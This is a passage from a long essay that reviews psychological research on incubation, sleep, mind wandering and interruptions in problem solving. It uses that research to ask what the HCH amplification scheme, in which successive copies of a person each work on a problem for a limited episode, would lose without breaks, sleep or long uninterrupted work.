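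The students then got another five seconds on each problem, either immediately or after about two minutes of other problems, and with either the old photograph or a new one. They solved more of the leftover problems after a delay, and more with a new photograph. The new photograph made a significant difference only after the delay, where the effect was small (d = 0.19). A second experiment with 120 students gave a similar result (d = 0.22).

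Smith and Beda predicted that a new photograph would help more after a delay than immediately. The difference was not significant in either experiment alone, and was barely significant when they combined the two (p = .045). They argue that rival theories can't account for the effect of the photographs, because the delay was the same for old and new ones and none contained hints. They accept that other mechanisms may operate alongside theirs.

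If breaks help because people forget, a fresh copy gets the same benefit without a break, unless a predecessor's notes or wording have the same effect as the old photograph. HCH could guard against this by giving some copies only the original problem, though they would repeat some work.

### Activation that keeps spreading

Ohlsson pointed out a weakness in the forgetting explanation in 1992. If wrong ideas fade during a break, useful ones should fade too. Ilan Yaniv and David Meyer had already proposed in 1987 that a second process runs alongside forgetting. In their account, memory is a network of concepts, and thinking about a problem activates the concepts linked to it, starting with the closest. Some activation remains after the person stops working and may slowly reach more distant concepts. When the person returns, one of these may be active enough to come to mind.

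On this account a longer break isn't always better, because the activation eventually fades. *Interrupted* draws on memory research to predict which break length works best. Long continuous work should produce strong activation that fades quickly, while several short sessions should produce weaker activation that lasts longer. People who worked continuously should therefore do best after a short break, and people who worked in short sessions after a longer one. If forgetting were the whole explanation, the longer break would be better for both groups.

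The second experiment tested this with breaks of five and ten minutes, which the students spent searching pictures for objects and comparing rotated shapes. They then returned to their unsolved problems and worked in the same way as before. The table gives the share of these problems they solved on this second attempt.

| How the students worked | No break | 5-minute break | 10-minute break |
|---|---|---|---|
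| One look of 30 seconds | 19% | 27% | 20% |
| Three looks of 10 seconds | 18% | 20% | 27% |

Spreading activation predicts this pattern, and the best length of break depended significantly on how people had worked (p = .02). The breaks didn't improve performance on problems the students hadn't seen before, so general refreshment can't explain the result. Breaks also helped about as much on neutral problems as on misleading ones, which is hard to explain if incubation consists only of forgetting.

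The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each of the six groups had about 29 people, and the direct comparisons between the five-minute and ten-minute breaks weren't significant (p = .10 and p = .12). In a more direct test after the break, the students had to decide as fast as they could whether strings of letters were words. If activation had reached the answers to unsolved problems, students who had taken a break should have recognized those answers more quickly, but they didn't. Sio and colleagues suggest that the test may not detect weak activation. That is possible, but then the case for spreading activation rests mostly on a pattern in the table that someone should try to reproduce.

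HCH would lose the benefit of spreading activation, because a copy's notes can include only the ideas it has already had, not those that were about to become available. A successor who reads the problem has to activate everything again from the beginning.

The loss needn't be large if episodes are long enough. The breaks in these experiments lasted between two and ten minutes. A copy with a day could easily set a problem aside for ten minutes, work on another question and come back to it. With Ought's limit of fifteen minutes, the same break would use up two thirds of the episode. The benefit is also modest: after the best breaks, students solved eight or nine more of every hundred leftover problems, and nearly three quarters remained unsolved. Asking another copy might well help more, depending on how often a fresh attempt succeeds.

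### Meeting the answer by accident

In 1995, Colleen Seifert, David Meyer and colleagues proposed a different explanation, which they called opportunistic assimilation. Someone who gets stuck stores the failure in memory in a way that makes it easy to recall. When they later come across something relevant, they connect it to the old problem and solve the problem. The break itself only gives them time to come across the clue. On this account, Archimedes noticed the water rise in his bath because he already had a problem that it helped him solve.

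If this is right, a break should help only people who have already reached an impasse, and only if they come across a useful cue during the break.

In the word test in *Interrupted*, the words that students judged included the answers to half of their unsolved problems. A student stuck on "stick", "point" and "maker" might see "match" on the screen a few minutes later. Students were no more likely to solve a problem when they had just seen its answer.

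Five students did notice the connection between the two tasks, and Sio and colleagues analysed their results separately. These students solved 38% of the misleading problems whose answers they had seen and 15% of the other misleading problems. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that a cue has to remind someone of the problem before it can help. The setting may also have made the cues less likely to help, since students who were sorting words from non-words as fast as they could had little reason to think about anything else.

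HCH has difficulty using a cue because the copy that meets it is usually not the copy that got stuck. A copy working on the history of measurement might come across a fact that would solve a problem elsewhere in the tree, but it wouldn't know about that problem, because tasks are split up so that no copy has to know about the rest. A person who works on several problems over many years knows about all of them, so they can notice when a fact found while working on one helps with another.

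HCH could partly replace luck with search. It could give thousands of copies the same unsolved problem, let each work until it got stuck, and then show each a different page from an encyclopedia. One copy would get the page with the right cue much sooner than one person would come across it by accident. This works only if a copy can reach a useful impasse within its episode, because the theory holds that the earlier failure makes people notice the cue. The method would therefore not work for problems that take months to get properly stuck on.

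### Unconscious work and wandering minds

The remaining possibility, which appealed to Poincaré and Wallas, is that the mind keeps working on the problem while the person is busy with something else. Unlike spreading activation, this work has a goal and makes progress towards it. If so, a longer break should allow more progress, and tasks that compete for the same mental resources should slow it down. A break should help even when it begins right after the person reads the problem, before they have any wrong ideas to forget.

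Ap Dijksterhuis and Loran Nordgren reported benefits of this last kind in 2006, for both decisions and creative ideas. In a large 2015 replication, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no such benefit for decisions.

Those who believe in unconscious work can point to research on what people do during the break. Macchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which the best filler task held people's attention but left them some spare mental capacity. That agrees with Sio and Ormerod's finding about demanding tasks, but less well with Liu and colleagues, who found in the larger set of results that how demanding the task was had no reliable effect.

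An easy task might help by letting the mind wander, an idea that *Inspired by Distraction* (Baird, Smallwood and colleagues, 2012) made popular. The researchers asked people for unusual uses of everyday objects, then gave each person an easy task, a more demanding one, a rest or no break. The easy task only required people to respond to a known target, while the demanding one required them to remember what they had just seen. Only the group with the easy task improved when they returned to the same objects, and they reported more mind wandering than the group with the demanding task. Thinking explicitly about the objects during the break made no difference, so if mind wandering helped, it did so without conscious work on the problem.

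In a *Response* to commentators, the psychologist Ken Gilhooly suggests that unconscious associations may drive a wandering mind from one topic to the next, spreading activation to parts of memory that the person wouldn't reach on purpose. Mind wandering would then be a form of the previous mechanism and wouldn't require a separate unconscious reasoner.

The effect itself is now in doubt. Steindorf, Hammerton and Rummel (2021), in *Mind Wandering Outside the Box*, tried to replicate it and found no advantage from the easy task. Teng and Lien (2022), in *Propensity or diversity?*, also found no advantage from the easy task, although people who did a breathing exercise during the break did better. The entry *Inspired by Distraction* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists another failed replication by Murray and colleagues (2024), who ran two studies with 443 people in total.

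Baird and colleagues' measure may have been at fault, since they asked about mind wandering only afterwards. But Bridget Smeekens and Michael Kane had interrupted people during the break to ask what they were thinking about, and found no relation between mind wandering and later creativity, however difficult the filler task was.

Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025), in *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, used similar interruptions and included puzzles with one right answer. Eighty-five students and employees of a food company in eastern China tried unusual uses and remote associates problems, and did an easy task for fifteen minutes before returning to each. Mind wandering had no significant effect on unusual uses. On the remote associates problems, people who were aware that their minds were wandering improved more on the easy problems they had seen before. Mind wandering without awareness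 was associated with worse results on new problems of moderate difficulty.

These two findings deserve little weight. Du and colleagues had expected the benefit to appear on problems of moderate difficulty, and there were only two easy problems in the original set. Two kinds of wandering, old and new problems, and three levels of difficulty make twelve combinations. Without correction, twelve independent tests at the usual threshold produce at least one false positive almost half the time. People came up with more uses after the break, but everyone had a break, so the improvement may just come from trying a second time.

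The more favourable 2025 result comes from creative writing. In *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts increases in creative performance*, McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan (2025) fixed their plan in advance and found that people whose minds wandered more during a break improved more when they returned to a writing task. This is a correlation between people, and those whose minds wander easily may also have more to add to a story the second time, with or without a break.

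If unconscious work is real, it is a bigger problem for HCH than any of the other explanations, because a copy can't tell its successor about work it isn't aware of. A copy could take a short break during its own episode, but if progress takes days, only longer episodes would help. The case for unconscious work currently depends on a few small experiments, which seems too little evidence to reject HCH.

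There is little evidence from people working on problems harder than remote associates. Gable et al. (2019) asked professional writers and physicists to report their most creative idea each day and what they had been doing when it came. About a fifth of the ideas came while they were neither working nor thinking about the topic. Those ideas were more likely to get them past an impasse and to feel like an "aha" than ideas they had at work. This finding fits all four mechanisms, because a physicist on a walk is forgetting, meeting cues and letting activation spread at the same time. The study had no control group, so we don't know which of those ideas would have come anyway if the person had kept working.

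## Whether sleep brings insight

A night's sleep is the longest break most people take from a problem, and many claim to have woken up with an answer. A copy in HCH doesn't sleep between getting a question and answering it unless its episode includes a night. If sleep helps people see a problem differently in a way that a waking break doesn't, most versions of HCH lack that benefit.

Researchers tell the stages of sleep apart mainly by recording the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. A sleeper first passes through N1, which is so light that people often believe they are still awake, then N2, and then the deep stage called slow-wave sleep. REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, normally follows. Researchers disagree about whether any of these stages matters for insight and, if so, which one.

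### A rule that nobody mentions

The best-known evidence comes from the number reduction task. Each puzzle is a string of eight digits, each of them 1, 4 or 9. The solver starts with the first two digits. If they are the same, the answer is that digit, and if they differ, it is the remaining one of the three, so 1 and 4 give 9. The solver then combines this answer with the next digit in the same way, and continues to the end of the string. The seventh answer is the solution.

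The string 1 4 4 9 1 9 1 9, for instance, gives the answers 9, 1, 4, 9, 9, 4, 1. The experimenters construct every string so that the last three answers repeat the previous three in reverse order. The second answer is therefore always the same as the last, and anyone who notices this can stop after two steps instead of seven. The experimenters don't tell participants that the pattern exists.

In 2004, Ullrich Wagner and colleagues reported that sleep more than doubled the number of people who found the rule. *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment. Participants solved 90 strings, had eight hours off, and then solved up to 300 more. Thirteen of the 22 people who slept during those eight hours found the rule, compared with five of the 22 who stayed awake through the night and five of the 22 who had their eight hours off during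 the day.

Wagner's team also tested two groups of 20 who had no break. One group worked in the evening and the other in the morning, after a night's sleep. Five people in each group found the rule. The morning group most resembles a fresh copy in HCH, which can begin its episode well rested but first sees the problem after the sleep. If these figures are right, sleep helps only when it comes between two periods of work on the problem.

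Later results have been less impressive. In a follow-up, Verleger and colleagues let people sleep for three hours between the two sessions, either early in the night, when slow-wave sleep is common, or late, when there is more REM sleep. Nine of the 29 people in the early group (31%) and five of the 26 in the late group (19%) found the rule, and neither group did clearly better than people who stayed awake. Verleger and colleagues blame the stress of waking people in the middle of the night. That may be right, but Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues (2018), in *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, note that one later team found the benefit in young adults but not in older ones, and that Wagner's own group didn't get the high rate again in another study.

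Verleger and colleagues think that deep sleep can turn knowledge a person has picked up without noticing into knowledge they can state. Some participants had become faster at the predictable answers before they slept, though they hadn't found the rule. These people were more likely to find it after early sleep than after late sleep. Like unconscious work, such learning would be missing from a copy's notes. However, seven of the 14 people who found the rule in this study had shown no such learning beforehand, so there must be other ways to find it.

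### Light sleep or deeper sleep

Thomas Edison supposedly napped with metal balls in his hands, so that they would drop and wake him just as he fell asleep. Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, tested a version of this with a plastic bottle. They gave 103 people the number reduction task, let them rest for 20 minutes in a dark room with the bottle in one hand, and then gave them more strings of digits to work on.

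Sixteen people found the rule before the break. Among the rest, 20 of the 24 who reached N1 but no deeper stage of sleep later found it, compared with 15 of the 49 who stayed awake and two of the 14 who reached N2. The N1 group spent only about a minute in that stage on average.

These people found the rule after 94 more strings on average, not as soon as they woke up, and those who had slept took about as long as those who hadn't. Seeing dreamlike images while dozing off made no difference either. The poor result for N2 is odd, because Wagner's sleepers must have spent a good part of the night in N2 and did very well.

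In *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments in a perceptual insight task*, Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025) set out to confirm the benefit of N1. They registered their predictions in advance and copied the nap procedure, but used a different task. Ninety people watched clouds of moving dots and learned which of two keys to press for each direction of movement. The direction was often hard to make out. After 350 trials, the colour of the dots also began to predict the right key, but participants weren't told. Anyone who noticed this could get nearly every trial right. The nap came 50 trials after the change.

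Fifteen people noticed the colours before the nap, and seven had unusable recordings, which left 68. The table shows how many people in each study had the insight after the break.

| Study | Stayed awake | Reached N1 only | Reached N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacaux and colleagues, number rule | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20 of 24 (83%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| Löwe and colleagues, colour rule | 10 of 18 (56%) | 14 of 22 (64%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

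The prediction about N1 failed. People who reached only N1 did not do significantly better than those who stayed awake (p = 0.75). This time, people who reached N2 did better than those who stayed awake (p = 0.038). Löwe and colleagues had predicted the opposite for N2, so this result needs its own replication. The difference between N2 and N1 wasn't significant in the same kind of test (p = 0.1), though a Bayesian analysis favoured N2 more strongly. The new task may explain the disagreement, but Löwe and colleagues say the reason is unclear.

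When all sleep stages are counted together, people who slept found the hidden rule more often in both studies. In one, 22 of 38 sleepers found it, compared with 15 of 49 people who stayed awake. In the other, 38 of 50 sleepers did, compared with 10 of 18. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to sleep. Everyone had the same chance to doze off, and those who did may differ from the others in ways that also affect whether they notice a hidden rule.

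Quiet rest may also be enough. Lacaux and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Michael Craig and colleagues in which more than twice as many people found the number rule after ten minutes of quiet rest in a dim room as after ten minutes of activity. Some of the people who rested may have drifted into N1, but Craig and colleagues didn't check.

### Magic tricks, puzzles and a video game

In both of these tasks, people already have a method that works and the insight is a shortcut, whereas someone stuck on a riddle has no method. Schönauer and colleagues tested 77 people on problems of the second kind. The participants tried to explain ten magic tricks they watched on video, and to solve a matchstick equation, the nine-dot problem and a puzzle with eight coins. Two groups had a gap of more than three hours between their first and second attempts. One group spent the gap mostly asleep and the other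 spent it awake. Of two more groups, one slept and the other stayed awake before making both attempts in a row.

People who slept between attempts later explained 19% of the tricks they had missed at first, compared with 22% for people who stayed awake between attempts and 20% and 21% for the groups without a gap. Sleep made no significant difference on the other puzzles either. Schönauer and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, which makes this a better test than the nap studies. But the study could reliably detect only medium or larger effects, and detecting a very small one would have required more than 750 people. The first attempt at each of the three puzzles also lasted no more than a minute, so many people may not have been properly stuck before they slept.

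Some evidence from a video game suggests that sleep can help. In *After Being Challenged by a Video Game Problem, Sleep Increases the Chance to Solve It* (Beijamini, Pereira and colleagues, 2014), 12 of 14 people solved a problem in the game after a nap, compared with seven of 15 who stayed awake. Schönauer and colleagues object that the paper doesn't report how well the two groups had been doing before the break. *Ill-Defined Problem Solving Does Not Benefit From Daytime Napping* used problems closer to the open-ended questions that people would want to put to HCH, and found that a nap improved neither the quality nor the creativity of the solutions.

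Bieth and colleagues suggest one reason the results differ so much. In studies where sleep helped, people had often met the solution before they slept, either as a hidden regularity or as an answer in another task. In a 2009 study by Denise Cai and colleagues, for example, naps with REM sleep helped people solve remote associates problems, but only when the answers had come up earlier in another context. The magic tricks contained no hidden regularity, and nobody had shown the participants the answers.

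### REM sleep and the hopscotch riddle

Most of these studies infer restructuring from success. Bieth and colleagues measured the two separately, using word networks to track how people's associations changed around the riddle about Zoe's stone. They had reason to think REM sleep might help, because people woken from it recognize a word faster after a weakly related word ("thief", then "wrong") than after a strongly related one ("hot", then "cold"). If REM sleep makes distant associations easier, it might help someone move from thinking of the sky overhead to thinking of a chalk drawing on the ground.

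The participants slept about 30% less than usual the night before and arrived at seven in the morning, when REM sleep comes more easily. They had ten minutes for the riddle and then rated pairs of words for their network. For the next 90 minutes, some napped and others worked on a thousand-piece jigsaw puzzle. Afterwards they unexpectedly got four more minutes for the riddle and then rated the same pairs again.

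After REM sleep, words that are normally far apart in meaning were closer together than in people who had stayed awake. This was true on three of the four measures: how strongly people linked two words, how short the path between them was, and how central each word was in the network. Compared with naps that contained only non-REM sleep, the difference was significant for path length and centrality but not for link strength. In a further analysis, REM sleep also appeared to have weakened the position of words from the riddle's usual reading relative to the others.

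These changes were small. The combination of sleep group and distance in meaning explained about 2% of the variation in centrality and 0.2% or less of the variation in the other two measures. Each of the 65 people in this analysis made up to 190 ratings each time, and the tests on links and paths treated the word pairs as separate observations, so tiny differences could be highly statistically significant.

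REM sleep didn't make people detectably better at solving the riddle. On the second attempt, four of the 20 people who had stayed awake solved it, as did one of the 20 who had only non-REM sleep and five of the 44 who had REM sleep (p = 0.36). With so few people, the true rate after REM sleep could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 25%, and the rate after staying awake anywhere from 6% to 44%. An experiment would need almost 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that REM sleep doubled the rate from 12% to 24%.

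A more informative test would check whether the people whose networks changed most were also the ones who solved the riddle. Bieth and colleagues couldn't do this, because only five people solved it after REM sleep, and one unusual person among five could create or hide a connection. REM sleep may loosen a person's usual reading of the riddle, leaving them to find the answer while awake. Or people's associations may shift during sleep in a way unrelated to solving the riddle. Giving each person several riddles would help, but each riddle needs its own list of words and another long round of ratings. An easier riddle might not help, because more people would solve it before the nap.

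Bieth and colleagues cite a nap study that did find a connection with success. People who spent a larger share of their afternoon nap in REM sleep did better at analogical transfer, which means using the solution to one problem to solve another with a similar structure. This is a correlation, so the REM sleep may not have caused the success.

### Playing a puzzle's sound to a sleeper

Targeted reactivation avoids the problem of differences between people by comparing puzzles within the same sleeper. Experimenters pair each puzzle with its own sound while the person tries to solve it, then quietly play the sounds of some of the unsolved puzzles during the night. In 2019, Kristin Sanders and colleagues did this with 57 people. The next morning, they solved about 32% of the puzzles whose sounds had played and 21% of the others. This is the most direct evidence that something happening during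 sleep can affect a particular problem. Bieth and colleagues mention another experiment in which such sounds, played during non-REM sleep, helped more with puzzles that cause fixation than with others.

The method doesn't always work. *Sleep Facilitates Problem Solving With No Additional Gain Through Targeted Memory Reactivation* reports a test of it with the video game. A whole night's sleep helped people solve a problem they had failed before, and those who solved it had spent more time in slow-wave sleep. Playing the sounds during slow-wave or REM sleep gave no further benefit.

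In *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset increases post-sleep creative performance*, Haar Horowitz, Esfahany and colleagues (2023) used sounds to introduce a theme into people's dreams as they fell asleep, and reported better creative performance afterwards. All of these methods need a sleeper who has already encountered the problem or theme, and a fresh copy in HCH has no memory of the problem for a sound to reactivate.

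### Between the question and the answer

A day-long episode has room for a nap, but a full night's sleep would take a third of it. Staying up instead may not harm insight much. Motomura, Iwayama and colleagues (2026), in *Partial sleep deprivation with a 2-h time-in-bed may not change divergent thinking*, let 27 young men sleep for either eight hours or two. The short sleepers were sleepier and less attentive the next day, but did not do significantly worse at tangrams, puzzles in which seven pieces must form a given shape. With 27 people, the study could easily have missed a modest loss. Motomura and colleagues also cite a review of eight studies in which a whole night without sleep tended to reduce creative performance. HCH can mostly avoid sleep loss by starting every copy well rested.

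Fresh copies can't replace sleep that comes after a first attempt, though. For riddles and magic tricks, researchers haven't reliably shown that such sleep helps, so there is little reason to think that HCH loses much. The case for sleep is stronger when a rule is hidden in a long series of examples, but the experimenters deliberately avoided prompting people to look for one. In HCH, one copy could go through all 90 strings looking for a quicker method, and might find in an hour what Wagner's sleepers found by chance the next morning. Someone would first have to suspect that there was a rule, and would have to keep the strings and their answers together. If each string had gone to a different copy, no copy would have seen the pattern repeat.

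If an episode lasts several days, a copy can work until it is stuck, sleep, and return with its own memory of the problem. A three-day episode with two eight-hour nights still leaves 56 hours awake. The designers of HCH could also stop the clock overnight. Ought rejected stopping a worker's timer because the worker would keep thinking during the break, but here that continued thinking would be the purpose. It's hard to say how much several nights would add, because these experiments included at most one night between two attempts at the same problem.

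## Months of work on one problem, and what interruptions cost

Few people in these experiments spent more than an hour on a problem, but scientists may spend years on the work that makes them famous. PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the hidden benefits of hitting a mental wall* describes recent experiments in which most people got stuck at some point. On the harder puzzles, the success rate was 36% when people had 30 seconds and 66% when they had 90. We can infer very little from that difference about how much a second year of work would help.

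Research differs from puzzles in more than length. Someone solving a puzzle is given the question, knows that an answer exists and already has the concepts it requires. Scientists may spend most of their years learning a field, collecting data and working out which question to ask, so a project's duration is a poor measure of how long anyone needed to think.

"Long immersion" can mean the total time a person spends on a problem or the longest stretch without a break. Someone who works on a proof for an hour a day spends 365 hours on it in a year, but never more than one hour at a time. Any one of those hours would fit in a one-day HCH episode, but the copy working on the last hour wouldn't remember the other 364.

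### Poincaré's fortnight

Henri Poincaré's work on Fuchsian functions is probably the most famous example of an idea that came during a break. A Fuchsian function repeats its values when one replaces *z* with (*az* + *b*)/(*cz* + *d*), for certain sets of numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, much as the sine function repeats its values when one adds 2π to *x*.

Poincaré first tried to prove that no such functions could exist. In the passage that Quotewise reprints, he says he sat at his table for "an hour or two" each day for fifteen days, trying many combinations without success. One evening he drank black coffee, couldn't sleep, and had so many ideas that he felt them collide. By morning he had established that a class of these functions existed.

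By then he had worked for 15 to 30 hours in sittings of at most two hours, and then for most of a night. That night, which reversed his original aim, is the best evidence in his story that uninterrupted time helps. But it was only one night, and a day-long episode would be long enough to include it.

Poincaré's better-known idea came a little later. He left his home in Caen for a geological excursion, and the journey made him forget his mathematics. According to Today in Science History's *Fuchsian Function Quotes*, he was stepping onto an omnibus in Coutances when he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He went on with a conversation and didn't verify the result until he got home. Two more ideas came to him away from his desk, one on a walk by the sea and the other on a boulevard during his military service.

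The omnibus idea needed no uninterrupted time, but it did need knowledge that Poincaré had acquired very recently. He could see that two sets of transformations were the same only because he knew both, and he had worked out one of them himself in the preceding weeks. A copy of Poincaré from before those weeks would not have known that set, but someone could have written it down for the copy, since it fits into a single formula. We can't tell whether the copy would then have seen the connection in a minute, or whether Poincaré saw it only because he had used the formula for so long.

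His memory of these events may also be wrong, since he described them about 28 years later, in the 1908 essay *L'Invention Mathématique*. The ideas in his story turned out to be right, but he admitted that the feeling of certainty that comes with sudden ideas sometimes deceived him.

Some documents from the time survive because Poincaré entered a competition that the Paris Academy of Sciences held in 1880. An editor's note to *Sur les fonctions fuchsiennes*, part of his entry, recommends it because readers can follow his ideas from their beginning. He also sent the Academy three supplements, which Jeremy Gray and Scott Walter published in 1997 as *Trois suppléments sur les fonctions fuchsiennes*. The first, from June 1880, already makes the connection with non-Euclidean geometry. The documents therefore support his account of the order and pace of his discoveries, but they don't show what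 he was thinking about when he put his foot on the step.

### Darwin's notebooks

Charles Darwin left a much better record, because he wrote down his thoughts about species as he had them. He began his first notebook on the subject in July 1837. On 28 September 1838 he wrote about Thomas Malthus's argument that populations grow faster than their food supply. In his autobiography, written in 1876, he remembered reading Malthus for amusement that October and being struck at once by the idea of natural selection.

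The psychologist Howard Gruber studied Darwin's notebooks for *Darwin on Man* (1974) and found a much slower process. Darwin's first theory involved "monads", simple organisms that arise spontaneously and whose descendants all die out after a fixed time. He gave up the monads within months but kept the branching tree of species he had drawn while thinking about them. He already knew about the struggle for existence before he read Malthus. On Gruber's reading, Darwin came close to natural selection several times without seeing its importance.

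Even Darwin's entry about Malthus shows little excitement, and the next day he wrote at length about the sexual curiosity of monkeys. He took about two more months to state the theory as a few short principles in his notes, and he was still adding to it in the 1850s.

Darwin worked on the problem for a long time, but he often stopped to do other work. During the fifteen months before he read Malthus, he also wrote a book about his voyage on the *Beagle*, edited volumes on the animals he had brought back, and went to Scotland to study the geology of Glen Roy. Gruber thought such overlapping projects were useful to Darwin because what he learned in one could help with another.

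This is partly encouraging for HCH. Darwin could have written most of his entries in a few minutes each, and he kept them where he could reread them. A chain of copies could also make many small revisions to a theory and record each one. However, if Darwin could write down something close to natural selection and pass over it, a copy could do the same. A reader may not recognize that an old note matters until they have learned what it explains. Darwin had that knowledge in his head whenever he reread his notebooks, but he had written down only a small part of it.

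Alfred Russel Wallace reached the same theory independently in 1858. By his own account, also given long afterwards, he thought of it within a couple of hours during an attack of fever, after remembering Malthus's book, which he had read more than a decade earlier. But he and Darwin shared some important preparation. Both had spent years collecting animals in the tropics or on long voyages, had thought about how species arise, and had read Malthus. A prepared person could evidently reach the theory without following the exact path Darwin's thoughts had taken.

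### Ten years of practice

Cases like these can't show how much preparation is usual. In the 1980s, the psychologist John Hayes counted the years between the start of 76 famous composers' serious musical study and their notable works, which he defined as those with at least five recordings listed in a standard catalogue. Of more than 500 such works, only three came before the composer's tenth year of study, and those came in the eighth or ninth. Painters and poets also needed years of preparation, though often fewer than ten.

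Hayes selected people who had become famous, so his data don't show how many others practised for ten years and produced nothing notable. Many composers started as small children, and some of their ten years may simply have been spent growing up. Still, there were remarkably few exceptions.

The composers spent these years learning their craft, and in that time they finished many minor pieces and took thousands of breaks. Hayes's result therefore supports the claim that breakthroughs need accumulated knowledge, but not the claim that they need uninterrupted work. We can meet the need for knowledge in HCH by choosing an experienced H, except in a field so new that nobody has ten years of experience in it.

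### Where ideas come during an ordinary week

A diary avoids the worst problem with Poincaré's account because people record their ideas the same day. *When the Muses Strike* (Gable et al., 2019) collected 750 ideas from 98 physicists and writers over two weeks, and 432 ideas from another 87 over one week. About 80% of the ideas came while people were working or absorbed in the problem, though the fifth that came during mind wandering tend to get the most attention.

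An hour of work was probably also more productive than an hour away from it. If people spent half their waking hours working or thinking about the problem, those hours yielded four times as many of these ideas as the other half. The study didn't report that share, so the real hourly ratio could be higher or lower.

When people were stuck on a project, their ideas were about twice as likely to come during mind wandering as when the project was going steadily (26% versus 14% in the first study, and 20% versus 9% in the second). But even when people were stuck, about three quarters or more of their ideas came while they were working or thinking about the problem.

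Gable and colleagues also asked people to rate their ideas again after three or six months. People rated ideas from mind wandering about as creative and important as their other ideas both times. On the day, they rated "aha" ideas as more important than others, by 0.97 points on a seven-point scale in the first study and 0.68 in the second. By the follow-up, the ratings of "aha" ideas had fallen by about 0.75 points more than those of other ideas, so most or all of the advantage had disappeared. This is another reason to distrust lists of great insights, because the "aha" feeling makes an idea memorable but is a poor guide to how much it will matter.

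Surveys of mathematicians give a more favourable picture of breaks. The journal *L'Enseignement mathématique* had asked mathematicians how they worked before Poincaré wrote his essay, and he was pleased that most of them agreed with him. Hadamard returned to the question in a 1945 book on mathematical invention. Peter Liljedahl later sent some of Hadamard's questions to prominent mathematicians, and many of the 25 who replied described ideas that came suddenly. In an online discussion titled *looking for a likely cause of a mental phenomenon*, someone who had written a dissertation on how mathematicians deal with being stuck said that virtually all who discuss their methods stress walking away from the problem.

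People with a striking story are probably more likely to answer such a survey, and these surveys had no comparison group who had to keep working without a break. They do show that successful mathematicians rarely treat an interruption as a disaster, which would be odd if breakthroughs depended on uninterrupted work.

### A puzzle to take home

Shaw (2020), in *Creative Problem-Solving in Mathematics*, tested uninterrupted work more directly. She gave students the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5, a plus sign and an equals sign, and asked them to make a true equation using each exactly once. Most people try to combine digits into larger numbers such as 23. The solution is to write the 2 as an exponent: 3² = 4 + 5.

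Everyone had six minutes for the puzzle. Some students worked continuously, while others took a two-and-a-half-minute break halfway through. Those who failed could keep thinking about the puzzle for three days, and reported whether they had solved it. The table shows the results for students who worked continuously and students who did an easy task during the break.

| | Solved in the laboratory | Solved later, of those who had failed |
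|---|---|---|
| First study, no break | 18% | 64% |
| First study, break | 22% | 44% |
| Second study, no break | 35% | 43% |
| Second study, break | 32% | 52% |

In the laboratory, the break made no significant difference in either study. After the first study, continuous work seemed to have prepared people to find the answer later (p = .04). Shaw suspected that they had got more thoroughly stuck and so become more sensitive to clues in daily life, as the theory of opportunistic assimilation predicts. She repeated the experiment to check, and the difference disappeared (p = .28). The students who had worked without a break were also less likely to say they had reached an impasse, and reaching one didn't predict whether they would solve the puzzle later.

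More time seemed to help. About half of those who failed in the laboratory solved the puzzle within three days, although nobody had told them to keep trying. Some came across a useful clue, like the student who was doing homework for an English course on "Form and Power" and realized that raising a number to a power requires no extra symbol. But 82% of these later solvers in the first study and 89% in the second said they were consciously thinking about the puzzle just before they solved it. For most of them, the three days probably helped mainly by giving them a chance to try again.

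Shaw and Ramirez, in *Mathematical Creativity*, gave 155 students a mathematics task and eight minutes to think of as many strategies as they could. They found evidence of a serial order effect, meaning that people's later ideas tend to be more original than their earlier ones. If copies in HCH have only a few minutes each and all start from the beginning, they may keep producing the same obvious ideas. A day-long episode leaves plenty of time to get past those, at least on a task of this size.

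### How people lose their place

If a break sets a thinker back, it is mostly because they forget what they were doing. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, developed a model of how this happens. They argued that people have no special store for goals and forget them in the same way as anything else. Many earlier theories had assumed that the mind keeps goals in a "stack", as computer programs often do. When a program has to deal with a subgoal first, it puts the current goal on the stack, and afterwards it takes the goal off exactly as it was.

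In the model, the most active goal in memory is the one that a person follows. A goal's activation, *m*, depends on how many times the person has retrieved it from memory, *n*, and on how long ago they formed it, *T*:

*m* = ln(*n* / √*T*)

Activation rises quickly while the person concentrates on a goal and then falls slowly. In Altmann and Trafton's simulation, a person can retrieve a goal once every tenth of a second. If someone concentrates on a new goal for two seconds and then turns to something else, *n* is 20, *T* in tenths of a second is also 20, and *m* is about 1.5. Forty seconds after the person formed the goal, *T* is 400 and *m* has fallen to 0, the level below which the person can't retrieve the goal without help. After an hour, *m* is about −2.2. By then the person has formed many newer goals and may retrieve one of those instead.

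A cue can make the old goal active again, but only if the person linked the cue to the goal before turning away. If a phone rings while someone is writing, they may look at the half-finished sentence for a moment before they pick up. After the call, the sentence can remind them of what they meant to say. Altmann and Trafton call the time between the ring and the conversation the interruption lag, and predicted that people would use it to prepare to resume writing.

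Researchers who study interruptions usually measure the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and a person's first action on the old task. Trafton and colleagues (2003) gave one group eight seconds' warning before each interruption and another group none. The warned group prepared more and resumed faster. The other group got faster with practice, which suggests that people can learn to cope with sudden interruptions. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people who were solving the Tower of London, a puzzle about moving objects between pegs. The solvers took longer to pick up their old goal when the interruption was longer or more complex.

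The ideal HCH has the perfect stack that Altmann and Trafton think people lack. Time stops for a copy while it waits for a reply, so it can resume with every thought as active as before. A real mathematician has to prove a lemma personally and may have lost track of the main argument by the time it is done. A copy has this advantage over the mathematician only until its episode ends, and workers in schemes like Ought's don't have it, because a different worker continues after the replies arrive.

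### Interruptions during harder work

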